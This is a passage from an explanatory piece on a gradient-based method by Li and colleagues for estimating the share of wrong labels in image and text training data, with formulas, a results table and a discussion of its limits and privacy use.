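Comparing the model's predictions with the labels doesn't reveal the wrong ones. This is the copying problem again, because a model that trains for long enough memorizes the wrong labels too. In one set of experiments, between 8% and 58% of the labels were wrong, but after 40 passes through the data, the model's predictions differed from at most 1.9% of the labels.

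Li and colleagues look at the gradient instead, which describes how each of the model's parameters would have to change to fit an example better. Let $g_i(y)$ be the gradient for example $i$ with label $y$, restricted to certain layers. They take the size of each entry and divide by the total:

$$q_i(y)=\frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y)\rVert_1}.$$

Memorizing a label shrinks the whole gradient, but the division removes the effect of size and leaves the pattern. A cat labeled "cat" has a pattern that fits the average cat's well. If the same cat is labeled "dog", the pattern combines the features of a cat with the error signal for a dog, so it resembles neither the average cat's nor the average dog's.

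To measure this fit, let $\mu_c$ be the average pattern of all the examples with label $c$. The margin

$$m_i(y)=\cos(q_i(y),\mu_y)-\max_{c\ne y}\cos(q_i(y),\mu_c)$$

is high if the pattern is closer to the average for label $y$ than to that of any other class. The audit finds the nearest other class, recomputes the pattern with that label, and flags the example if its margin goes up. The estimated error rate, or reading, is the share of examples that it flags.

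The accuracy of the reading depends on two quantities. Let $\rho$ be the true share of wrong labels, $R$ the share of wrong labels that the audit flags (its recall), and $P$ the share of flagged labels that are really wrong (its precision). Wrong labels that the audit flags make up $\rho R$ of all examples, and they also make up a share $P$ of the reading. Therefore

$$\text{reading}=\rho\,\frac{R}{P}.$$

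The reading equals the true error rate if $R=P$, because missed errors and false alarms then cancel out, and is too low if $R<P$. In the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the audit caught 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The reading was 28.9%, compared with a true error rate of 39.4%.

The next table gives results for one type of image model. "Random errors" are labels that the researchers changed at random. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and Food-101N contains web photos of dishes.

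| Labels | Really wrong | Reading after 2 passes | Reading after 40 passes | Share of true rate after 40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, mildest human errors | 8.3% | 9.2% | 4.5% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, noisiest human errors | 39.4% | 38.8% | 28.9% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20.3% | 21.8% | 19.4% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 41.3% | 40.3% | 19.2% | 46% |
| CIFAR-100, no errors | 0.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | – |
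| Food-101N, web labels | 19.2% | 36.1% | 13.1% | 68% |

For this model, the fully trained audit recovered 54% to 96% of the true error rate on CIFAR-10. With a second type of image model, it recovered as little as 43% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on CIFAR-100 with human labeling errors. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how well the model fits its training labels alongside the audit's estimate. If the model fits nearly all of them, the estimate is probably too low. If it has learned only some of them, as with Food-101N after two training passes, the audit also flags correct labels that the model hasn't learned yet.

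This condition is useful because an auditor can check the fit without true labels. However, the pattern comes from experiments and is not guaranteed to hold. After 40 passes, the audit still flagged 1.0% of the CIFAR-100 labels when none of them was wrong, so even a fully trained model can produce an estimate that is too high. Calculating $R$ and $P$ themselves would require trusted labels.

The audit also detects errors only if they are inconsistent enough, because the averages $\mu_c$ come from the same labels it is checking. If a labeller called every truck a car, there would be no truck average to compare with. When Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in some CIFAR-10 classes to one similar class, 20.1% of all labels were wrong and the audit estimated 17.9%. Most labels in each class were still correct in that test, but an AI labeller that consistently follows one wrong rule could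 produce a class in which most labels are wrong.

The method has an advantage for private data, because the owner can run the calculations and send the auditor only $2K+4$ numbers per example, for $K$ classes, along with a few totals for each class. For CIFAR-10, that is 24 numbers per photo. The auditor can reproduce every flag from what the owner sends. The attack that Li and colleagues tried recovered little about the original images from these numbers. The auditor still has to trust that the owner calculated them honestly, so this arrangement suits a hospital that wants help with its labels better than a company whose claims are in dispute.

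The audit did much worse on text, which most AI labels concern. The researchers tested three language models on tasks such as sorting news articles and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. About 40% of the labels were wrong. After one pass through the data, the audit's readings on the tasks with random errors were between 40% and 47%. Once the models had memorized the wrong labels, the readings fell to between 1% and 12%.
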